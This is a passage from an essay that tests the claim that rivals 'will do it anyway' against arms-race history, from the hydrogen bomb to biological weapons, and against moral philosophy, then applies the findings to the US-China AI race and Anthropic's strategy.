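The American bomb then led the Soviet Union to speed up its own project. Stalin had set up a small atomic project in 1942, after receiving intelligence about German work. It was still small in May 1945, when its leaders asked for another 400 people at its main laboratory. On August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway, so Hiroshima probably affected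 his urgency more than his ambition. Still, fear of a nonexistent German bomb helped bring forward the Soviet one.

### The decision to build a hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei, and adding more fuel can make it more powerful almost without limit. Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned hardest for the Super, had written in an October 1945 letter that if such a bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", though people could delay it by some years. *In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, quotes the letter.

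The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met at the end of October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. Its members gave such an effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of them would endorse it. The same report asked for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, so they weren't opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

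Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one, but thought an American program wouldn't deter it from doing so. They also thought that if the Soviets used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. So they could reject the argument that the United States must build a Super because the Soviets might, without having to show that Stalin would hold back.

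The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. Their plan needed no inspectors because nobody could be confident that a design worked without a test explosion, which other countries would probably detect.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, replied with an argument very close to the independence claim. They told President Truman that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere" and that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. On January 31, 1950, Truman met his three main advisers on the question for seven minutes. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice."

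Truman asked only whether the Russians could build the bomb. His choice also depended on whether they would build it, and on whether they would if the United States didn't, because countries don't build every weapon they can.

### Was there a missed chance?

McGeorge Bundy, who had been John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the United States may have missed a chance to keep hydrogen bombs out of the world. He thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, building the bomb or renouncing it unilaterally. But nobody showed him a third, an agreement with Moscow to ban thermonuclear tests, which Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing. Bundy blamed secrecy, hostility between the two camps of advisers, and Truman's wish to decide before the public found out. He also thought the chance was brief, because a test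 ban could prevent the bomb only if it came before the first test.

Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed. His complaint was that nobody asked him, or even studied the idea.

Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, thought it would have been fairly safe for the United States to hold off on developing the hydrogen bomb, even if Stalin had gone ahead. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he compared what happened with two hypothetical histories in which the United States waited until the Soviet Union tested a bomb powered partly by fusion, as it did in August 1953.

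| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Late 1955 or early 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Late 1955 or early 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst plausible case, the two countries would have tested superbombs within months of each other. York argued that this wouldn't have mattered much, because a country needs several years to build an arsenal after a successful test. In the meantime, the United States would have had far more atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton one for the largest targets. York put the chance that restraint would lead to an agreement at well below 50 percent, but thought the possible benefit was worth a small risk.

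York may have underestimated the domestic political risk. Bundy pointed out that a president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb and then watched the Soviet Union test one would have been in terrible trouble.

### What Soviet files add

In 1982 Bundy knew of no sign that the Soviet government had hesitated. Documents made public since then suggest that it did hesitate, at least about how fast to go. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Soviet physicists had been studying fusion weapons since 1945, partly because spies reported that the Americans were. In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed description of an American design. Stalin's government took this as evidence that the United States might soon make major advances, and that June it ordered formal research on a hydrogen bomb.

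A year later, Soviet physicists met to review the work and recommended how to proceed. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the nuclear program, made no new administrative decisions until Truman's announcement. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Beria then asked for draft decrees at once and sent them to Stalin within weeks, in late February, with a letter saying that the enemy would have this weapon, so the Soviet Union needed it too. Stalin signed them immediately.

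The delay makes it look as if the Soviets were reacting to an American decision. Beria was busy with the first atomic test until late August 1949, which would explain part of the delay, but for the next five months he could have sped up work on the hydrogen bomb and didn't. The physicists did keep working during those months, and in December the Soviet weapons laboratory assigned more theorists to the problem.

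People who knew Stalin's system doubted that American restraint would have stopped him. Andrei Sakharov, who devised the first Soviet thermonuclear design, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen restraint as "a clever feint" or as stupidity, and would have pressed on either way (quoted in Fandom's *Andrei Sakharov*). Holloway began his research sympathetic to the idea that more openness with Stalin could have prevented the nuclear race, but ended it unconvinced. According to a notice of his book in Amok Dispatch, he thought Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality" made him unlikely to match American restraint.

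Even when a rival would build a weapon anyway, holding back can delay it. Stalin would probably have built a hydrogen bomb whatever Truman did, but he would probably have got it later if the United States had held back. American tests showed Soviet scientists that much larger explosions were possible. In November 1955 they told their leaders that, judging by the size of those explosions, the Americans had probably found the same new principle. A delay of two or three years could have mattered, because Stalin died in March 1953, and York thought his successor Nikita Khrushchev was more interested in limiting arms.

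### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies believed too much of this, and in August 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

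| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| American estimate of August 1958 | Up to 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| American estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number, as historians now understand it | About 4 |

In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the missile gap with the Soviet Union was in America's favor. The United States Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, had produced some of the highest estimates of Soviet missile strength, while the Army and Navy were more skeptical.

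The United States built up anyway. By the later 1960s it had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on 41 submarines. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, admitted in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed so large a force if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. American officials had seen that the Soviets could build a large missile force and had built up their own in case they did. McNamara called the result an "action-reaction phenomenon".

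The reaction came after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union backed down while it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. Holloway says Soviet leaders then decided to match American numbers. They did this mainly because they thought the Americans would never treat them as equals otherwise, not because they needed the extra weapons to destroy particular targets. By 1972 they had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles.

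The missile gap is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can help make itself true, but Soviet actions also contributed to the race. Khrushchev's boasting helped cause the American build-up, and his decision to put missiles in Cuba led to the crisis that persuaded his government to catch up. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter also pointed out in 1974 that American forecasters, after exaggerating the Soviet threat in the late 1950s, mostly predicted too few Soviet missiles during the 1960s. If overestimates had been the main cause of the race, it should have slowed when they stopped.

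### Biological weapons

In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for other countries to do the same. He acted out of national self-interest. Germs are unreliable on a battlefield, and nuclear weapons could already deter an enemy from using germs. His advisers also worried that further American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no system of inspections.

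The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its program. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that pretended to do civilian research. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on Soviet biological weapons, including versions of anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments didn't learn the scale of the program until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Moscow didn't admit to it until 1992.

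This case is the strongest historical evidence for the claim that "they will do it anyway". The United States held back, while its rival continued and took advantage of a treaty to do more in secret.

Many people in the Soviet program, however, thought the Americans were lying about giving up their weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to suggest to Moscow that a secret American program was continuing. If Garthoff is right, the United States led the Soviets to doubt a renunciation that was real. Nobody knows how much this influenced Soviet leaders, who had many other reasons for suspicion.

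Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons still looks right. The Soviet program never let the Soviet Union dictate terms to the United States, and an American program would have added little to the protection nuclear weapons already provided. As the scientists had argued about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, "they will do it anyway" is a reason to do it too only if matching the rival would make you safer.

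### The withdrawals of 1991

On September 27, 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove similar weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but didn't make his own cuts depend on its reply. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar withdrawals and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. By contrast, the two governments had spent nine years negotiating the treaty on long-range weapons that they signed that July.

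If Americans had assumed in 1991 that Moscow would keep its weapons whatever Washington did, they would have missed an excellent opportunity for both sides to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons. But the circumstances were very favorable. Gorbachev already wanted cuts, his economy was failing, and hardliners had tried to overthrow him in August. Both governments feared that weapons scattered across the disintegrating Soviet Union might fall into the wrong hands. Neither could properly check the other's withdrawals, though, and Russia still has many short-range nuclear weapons.

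The Soviet Union responded to American restraint in nearly opposite ways in 1969 and 1991, although the same Communist Party governed the country both times. The country's leaders, economy and fears had changed. The independence claim can therefore be true of a country under one leader and false under another. Knowing how the Soviet Union would respond in 1969 would have helped Americans little in predicting its response in 1991.

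### "When we build, they build"

Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, told Congress in 1979 that Soviet military spending hadn't responded to American restraint. People usually quote him as saying, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." A recollection in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* changes the second half to "When we cut, they built even more."

In the familiar version, the Soviet Union builds regardless of what America does, which is the independence claim. In the version from the memoirs, American cuts encourage the Soviets to build more, so a strong American effort should hold them back. Someone who believes the familiar version can't also say that an American buildup deters the Soviets from building.

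The missile figures seem to support Brown, but they leave out improvements to American forces. According to the same memoirs, the United States stopped at 1,000 land-based missiles while the Soviet Union went on to 1,600, and stayed at 40 missile submarines while the Soviet Union reached 62. From 1970 the United States put several warheads on each of many missiles. Its number of long-range warheads more than doubled during the decade, so a Soviet planner counting them would not have seen much restraint.

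Social scientists have tried to measure the reaction directly. Most start from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of war. In the model, a country's military spending *x* changes each year by

*ky* − *ax* + *g*,

where *y* is its rival's spending, *k* is how strongly it reacts to that spending, *a* is how much the burden of its own spending restrains it, and *g* is its underlying hostility or ambition. The independence claim is that *k* is zero.

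Suppose the United States spends 50 and the Soviet Union has a *k* of 0.3, an *a* of 0.5 and a *g* of 10. Soviet spending then settles at 50. If the United States cuts its spending to 20 and keeps it there, Soviet spending falls to 32. Now suppose *k* is 0 and *g* is 25, with *a* unchanged. Soviet spending again settles at 50, but stays there after the American cut. An observer who saw both countries spending 50 couldn't tell which kind of rival the United States faced. Like Brown, he would need to watch what happened after a cut.

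Studies of actual military spending have not found that rivals react to each other in a clear, steady way. Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward concluded in 1981 that domestic politics and economics explained American, Soviet and Chinese military spending better than an arms-race model did. Charles Ostrom and Robin Marra found in 1986 that American budgets did respond to estimates of Soviet spending. If both findings are right, the United States may have been reacting to Soviet spending that was driven mostly by domestic politics and economics.

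These results support the independence claim less than they appear to, because the Soviet figures are unreliable. The official Soviet defense budget was false, so the CIA estimated what Soviet forces would have cost at American prices. When the United States raised soldiers' pay in the early 1970s to replace the draft, the estimated cost of the same Soviet army rose too. In 1983 the CIA also concluded that the growth of Soviet military spending had slowed sharply after 1976. So the build-up that Brown described as unstoppable had already slowed considerably when he spoke.

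Timing can also make one side's reaction to the other hard to detect. John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued in 1988 that each superpower tried to anticipate the other. If Moscow raised its budget because it expected an American increase, both budgets would rise together, and a researcher looking for a delayed Soviet response would find none.

### Weapons that states could have built and didn't

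Famous arms races are a biased sample, because people write fewer books about races that never started. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. In a 2019 article on arms control for military AI, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas drew on this record to argue that international norms and institutions can slow or even stop the spread of a powerful weapon. His *Paths Untaken* (2022) covers a wider range of technologies that states considered and then abandoned or never pursued.

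The AI researcher Katja Grace made a similar argument in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She listed technologies that people have held back despite strong reasons to develop them, including human cloning, some kinds of genetic engineering, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). She thought people who call restraint in AI impossible had forgotten how often societies decline to do profitable or useful things.

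Many of these examples are weak tests of the independence claim. No country feared that cloning would let a rival dominate the world, for instance. The nuclear cases are better tests, but several countries that decided not to build nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and South Korea, had American protection and were under American pressure.

Argentina and Brazil are a better example for critics of the AI race. They were regional rivals with secret uranium enrichment programs, and in the 1970s each had reason to think the other might build a bomb. Neither had a superpower's promise to defend it against the other. In the 1980s their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect them. An Argentine who said "if we don't, Brazil will" would have been making a plausible guess, but neither country built a bomb.

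But Argentina and Brazil weren't bitter enemies, and both had moved from military to civilian rule by 1985. Their example shows that rivals can escape a race, but it doesn't show that the United States and China could do so easily.

### How far the history applies to AI

The hydrogen bomb would have been unusually easy to give up in one respect. The General Advisory Committee knew of no peaceful use for it, so renouncing it would have cost the economy nothing. AI is useful in almost every industry, and companies would keep developing it even if both governments lost interest in military power. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because the same laboratories can make vaccines and weapons. The comparison is worrying because the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons program, Biopreparat, behind civilian research for years. A superintelligence project would probably be harder to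 hide because of the size of its data centers.

A mistaken belief in an "AI gap" could last longer than the belief in a missile gap did. Satellites ended that belief because missile launchers are large and stay in one place, but no photograph can show how capable a model is. But Rendall and colleagues note that AI development doesn't yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear race. American officials can download and test many Chinese models, whereas Roosevelt couldn't examine anything Heisenberg had built. So they should find it easier to avoid Roosevelt's mistake of imagining a large program where there was only a small one.

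York thought falling briefly behind was safe partly because a country needs years to turn one successful test into an arsenal. That may not apply to AI. A company can put a new AI to work as soon as training ends, so a delay that was harmless in 1955 might be dangerous now. York's other reason, America's existing stock of nuclear weapons, still applies unless AI makes it possible to counter them.

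Anthrax could leak, but none of these weapons could pursue goals of its own. The danger of losing control of AI gives both sides a reason for restraint that Truman and Stalin didn't have, provided both believe the danger is real.

The choice of cases matters as much as the differences in technology. Someone can make restraint look naive by citing Nixon and Biopreparat, or make races look like mistakes by citing the German bomb and the missile gap. The main cases also aren't independent, since four of the five come from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the fifth produced the atomic bomb that helped start that rivalry.

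We also know most about governments that lost wars, collapsed or had important defectors. A secret program that stayed secret wouldn't appear in the history, which makes rivals look more restrained than they were. A government that quietly decided not to build a weapon may also have left little evidence, which makes rivals look less restrained than they were. A fairer test would list every pair of rivals that could have built a particular weapon, including those that never did, and compare what each country did when the other held back and when it didn't.

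## Whether "they will do it anyway" justifies doing it

Even if China would pursue dominance through AI whatever the United States did, that alone wouldn't show that the United States should pursue it too. A thief who takes your wallet can't excuse himself by pointing out that another thief was about to take it. But sometimes "someone else would have done it" does seem like a good reason. For example, a decent man might become a prison guard because he knows that the only other applicant beats prisoners.

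### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who would probably speed up the research.

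Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce overall, would have to tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious. He thought this answer was wrong because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. He held that it is absurd to expect a man to drop a conviction around which he has built his life because other people's plans have changed which act would produce the most happiness. If the utilitarian is right, a keen weapons chemist can oblige George to work on weapons just by applying for the same job. Similarly, a government that must do whatever its worst rival would otherwise do lets that rival determine its policy.

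But Williams thought that what others would do can matter. In his second example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a traveler named Jim shoots one. Williams thought that Jim probably should, though he denied that this was obvious. The possible stakes in AI are much closer to Jim's than to George's.

Williams also warned that examples like these leave out other choices the person might have and how the person got into the situation. Both omissions matter for AI, because the United States can negotiate as well as race or hold back, and it helped to create the contest it is in.

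Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discussed a scientist who used the excuse that others would do the work anyway, along with British arms sales to South Africa. He thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find the excuse hard to answer. Yet if it is valid, it justifies almost anything, since somebody will always agree to be a hired killer or to run a gas chamber.

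Glover didn't think refusing to take part was enough. He named that attitude after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who had said that a lie might come to rule the world, but not with his help. Someone who lives this way may avoid doing wrong himself while other people suffer as a result.

Glover preferred to look for effects that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something more useful to do, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal might also make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without losing it, years of pretending may make him dishonest in other ways. Glover admitted that even with these effects, a scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might still do better to take the job.

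Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence in it and sell too. An AI race could spiral the same way, because each new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry.

Glover also showed why an effect that seems too small to notice can still count. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so this time each takes one bean from every villager's plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all the villagers go hungry again. AI companies can make the same mistake about how much they speed up AI development. If ten companies each bring dangerous AI forward by three months, each may think its own contribution trivial, but together they have brought it forward by two and a half years.

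### Two arguments that sound alike

People who say "it will happen anyway" may add "so my part does no harm" or "so it's better that I do it". These arguments are hard to combine. The United States has a reason to hurry only if it matters who builds advanced AI, and if it matters a great deal, an American company can't say that its own part changes nothing.

Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls the no-harm version the "inconsequence argument". In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. If they had, an American official could presumably have defended the sale by saying that they could have bought the gas from Britain.

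At best, the no-harm argument removes an objection to doing something. The reason to do it has to come from somewhere else, and it may be a bad one. Christensen cites the philosopher Victor Tadros's variation on Jim's case, in which the soldier offers Jim some jellybeans to kill a villager whom the soldier will otherwise kill himself. The villager is no worse off if Jim accepts, yet Jim would surely be wrong to do so. Arms dealers differ from Jim in that they may not intend anyone to be harmed. But they should at least find out beforehand whether another seller exists. An official who approves a sale without checking has acted badly, even if the buyer turns out to have had other offers.

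The claim that a democracy must lead relies on the second version, the better-hands argument. Anthropic states this argument plainly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its AI should behave. The company calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". If powerful AI "is coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have labs that focus on safety at the frontier than leave it to others. This reasoning also uses the inevitability premise, though Anthropic states the premise conditionally.

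### When each side can truthfully blame the other

Two people can both be to blame for a harm even if each can truthfully say that the other would have caused it anyway. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and that either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway. If that cleared them both, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd.

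Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. To find whose acts belong in the set, he looked for the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In this case the group is X and Y.

Suppose the United States and China each build a superintelligence they can't control, and either system alone would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Leaders of each country could truthfully say that holding back on their own would have saved nobody. They would still have caused the catastrophe together, since it would not have happened if both had held back. Their engineers could make the same excuse, as the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu already does when he says that other companies' models would develop without him.

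A defender of lead-seeking can object that the United States isn't just firing a second bullet but trying to improve the result. Two more of Parfit's cases show when that defense works. In both, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y then kills him painlessly.

- In one case, Y would have killed the man even if X had never poisoned him. Parfit blames both of them.
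- In the other, Y acts only because the man is already dying, and by doing so saves someone else's life. Parfit blames only X and thinks Y did the right thing.

Advocates of a democratic lead think the United States is like Y in the second case. That is true only if China is as certain to seek dominance as the poison is to kill, and the United States is seeking dominance only because of China's bid. A country that would seek dominance even without a rival is like Y in the first case. Trump's 2025 order committing the United States to "global AI dominance" didn't make that commitment depend on what China does.

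The two countries may also be in an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. Parfit discusses a similar problem, in which two people each did the best they could given what the other did, but the result would have been better if both had acted differently. Parfit says each should have asked whether he could have persuaded the other to change course with him.

So "we had to race because they were racing" can be true and still be an inadequate excuse. A government that gives this excuse should also be able to show that it seriously tried to get both sides to stop. But Parfit's principle doesn't require a government to hold back alone, and he recognized that such problems are harder to solve among nations. His example was the spread of nuclear weapons, which he thought may have no easy solution without a world government.

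### What the better-hands argument requires

The better-hands argument can be a good one. It would justify George in taking the job if four things were true:

1. The other man really would do the work if George didn't.
2. George's taking the job wouldn't make the weapons arrive sooner or turn out worse.
3. George would do the work less dangerously than the other man.
4. George could go on doing it less dangerously for as long as it mattered.

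People often assume the first condition without checking it. *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, questions whether countries that lose American weapons would quickly find another supplier. China would very probably build a strong AI industry whatever the United States did, but there is much less reason to think it would seek dominance. The condition also has to stay true. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project when he stopped fearing a German bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

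George's case also differs from the AI race because the laboratory has only one vacancy. If George takes the job, the other man doesn't get it, but if the United States builds a superintelligence, China could still build one too. The American superintelligence would prevent a Chinese one only if the first superintelligence let its owner stop all the others, which is the dominance claim. Anyone who compares the United States to George has therefore already assumed that claim.

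The second condition is about timing as well as results. Murder is wrong partly because it makes someone die sooner, even though everyone dies eventually. Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, a country that brings it forward by three years takes away three years in which people could have learned to control it. American progress also helps China, as OpenAI's first reasoning model helped DeepSeek.

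One supplier also doesn't simply replace another. Christensen notes that an extra arms dealer may push prices down, so that a brutal government can afford more weapons than it otherwise would have. An extra country racing to build AI could likewise attract more money and talent to the field. Export controls are less open to this objection than faster building is, because they don't directly bring superintelligence closer, although they may make China more determined to catch up.

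The claim about democracies is strongest on the third condition. If some government had to control an extremely powerful AI, nearly everyone who values freedom would prefer a government that voters can remove and newspapers can criticize. But only its own citizens could vote it out. Britain gave all its adults the vote in 1928 but ruled India until 1947 without giving Indians the same power over their government. A democracy that dominated the world would likewise answer to a small minority of the people in its power. That might still be much better than rule by a dictatorship, but not as good as advocates make it sound. If the AI escaped human control, it would hardly matter which kind of government had built it.

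The fourth condition is the most doubtful, because a democracy with dominant AI might not remain a democracy. Elected leaders obey courts and leave office partly because soldiers, officials and workers could refuse to help them defy a ruling or stay in power. AI could replace most of those people. Legislatures and courts also take months to investigate something that a large group of AI systems might finish in an afternoon.

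A dominant position would pass to every later president too, including ones whom today's advocates would never trust with it. If each president had a 3% chance of using it to end democracy, the chance that one of them would do so over ten presidencies would be about 26%. The 3% is invented, but small risks add up when the position is permanent and each election chooses someone new to hold it.

This is a reason to put limits in place early, though it doesn't show that American and Chinese dominance would be equally bad. Amodei has proposed bans on domestic mass surveillance and on using fully autonomous weapons at home. Anyone who relies on the better-hands argument should want such bans well before a lead turns into dominance, since a government that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would have little reason to accept them.

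### The careful lab

As a company, Anthropic faces the same problem. It says AI could be extremely dangerous, and it builds some of the most powerful AI in the world. Its answer is to build AI carefully. In his September essay, Amodei argued that a company that refuses to build AI may deprive people of the technology's benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that haste is dangerous too.

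In November Amodei explained how one careful company could lower the risk from all of them. It can publish safety techniques that competitors then use. It can attract talented people by behaving responsibly, which pushes other companies to match it. It can also tell the public about the dangers, which leads to better oversight. He says that when people join Anthropic because of some good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

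Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both build AI, and Anthropic hopes its example will make OpenAI more careful. This isn't quite the better-hands argument, because Anthropic doesn't take OpenAI's place as George would take the other chemist's.

But if competitors respond to what Anthropic does, they won't act the same way regardless. A company that copies Anthropic's safety tests to attract engineers may also match Anthropic's pace to keep its own customers. Amodei writes that a careful company has more influence when it leads, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

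A rough calculation shows how much this admission could matter. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% if Anthropic didn't exist, and its good example lowers this to 16%. Suppose its success also makes dangerous AI arrive a year earlier. If losing that year of safety research raises the 16% risk by more than a quarter, the risk exceeds 20%, and the world would have been safer without Anthropic.

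Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and he says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That may be true, but nobody can observe how OpenAI and Google would have behaved without Anthropic. Some of the visible evidence is discouraging. For example, Brundage described cuts in the time companies give outside testers. If the race to the top were working, one would expect that time to have grown.

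Whether Anthropic can stay careful is also in question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says but thinks his worries come second to his commercial ambitions. His evidence is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and wasn't worried enough to delay. Karpf also doubts that the independent evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies would stay independent. He expects that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Inspectors also work inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit them.

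Karpf wrote this in September. In November, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies. The proposal answers part of Karpf's complaint, because a company is more likely to stay careful if the law requires it.

In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei adds that a careful company can still get others to raise their standards to some extent when it isn't in the lead. If so, the same may be true of countries. The United States could publish methods for controlling AI, and China would have its own reasons to use them, whichever country had the better models.

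### What leaders owe their citizens

People who want a democracy to lead in AI have a good reply to much of this. George can act on his scruples because he is mainly risking his own family's comfort. A president who holds back is risking the lives and freedom of more than 300 million people, and it isn't his job to rely on the good behavior of the Chinese Communist Party to protect them. Williams noticed that George's wife has some reason to care about his integrity, while the captives have no reason to care about Jim's. Americans living under Chinese domination would similarly get little comfort from their president's integrity.

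In a related point, Glover says that a government might decide to disarm if it asks only what would happen if everyone disarmed and ignores how other states will really behave. If no other state disarmed, it could be destroyed. This seems to be only common sense, but it is enough to refute the view that a government should hold back on principle whatever the consequences.

However, racing also puts the same people's lives at risk. It could provoke a war, or lead a company to release an AI that nobody can control. A president who owes his citizens safety should choose whichever policy puts them in less danger. That choice depends on the break-even probability, which is how likely China must be to seek dominance anyway for holding back to be more dangerous than racing, so the duty to protect citizens isn't enough by itself to determine the policy.

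Xi Jinping could also claim a duty to protect his 1.4 billion citizens. If that duty entitled a leader to seek dominance, it would entitle both leaders to seek it. They can't both dominate, though both countries can be safe from attack at the same time. A defender of lead-seeking might answer that the United States has a better claim because it is a democracy. That may be so, but this is the better-hands argument, and the defender still has to show that its four conditions hold.

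The duty most clearly supports making sure that no rival can dominate. A man who fears burglars may lock his doors and buy an alarm, but his fear doesn't entitle him to take over his neighbor's house. For the United States, the equivalent would be to keep nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike, use its best AI to repair its software, watch Chinese progress closely, and keep enough chips and trained people to speed up if China makes a bid for dominance. When Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, he kept research on defenses such as vaccines, so the United States was not helpless when the Soviet Union cheated, even though it hadn't matched the Soviet program.

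But if AI were improving fast enough for a lead of months to be decisive, a country might have to stay very close to the frontier to be ready and safe. To the Chinese government, that could look just like an attempt to dominate.

The two aims would still lead to different choices. A government that wants only to be safe could accept a limit on both countries if it could check that China was complying. It could also stop adding to its lead once it was secure. A government that wants dominance would have to refuse the limit, because accepting it would mean giving up that aim.

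Readiness wouldn't be enough in one situation, where the first country to build superintelligence could disarm all the others and no agreement or threat could prevent it. A leader who wanted to keep his citizens safe might then have to try to build it first. But "they will do it anyway" would be only part of his justification. He would also need good evidence that the first country could disarm the others and that no agreement or threat could prevent it.
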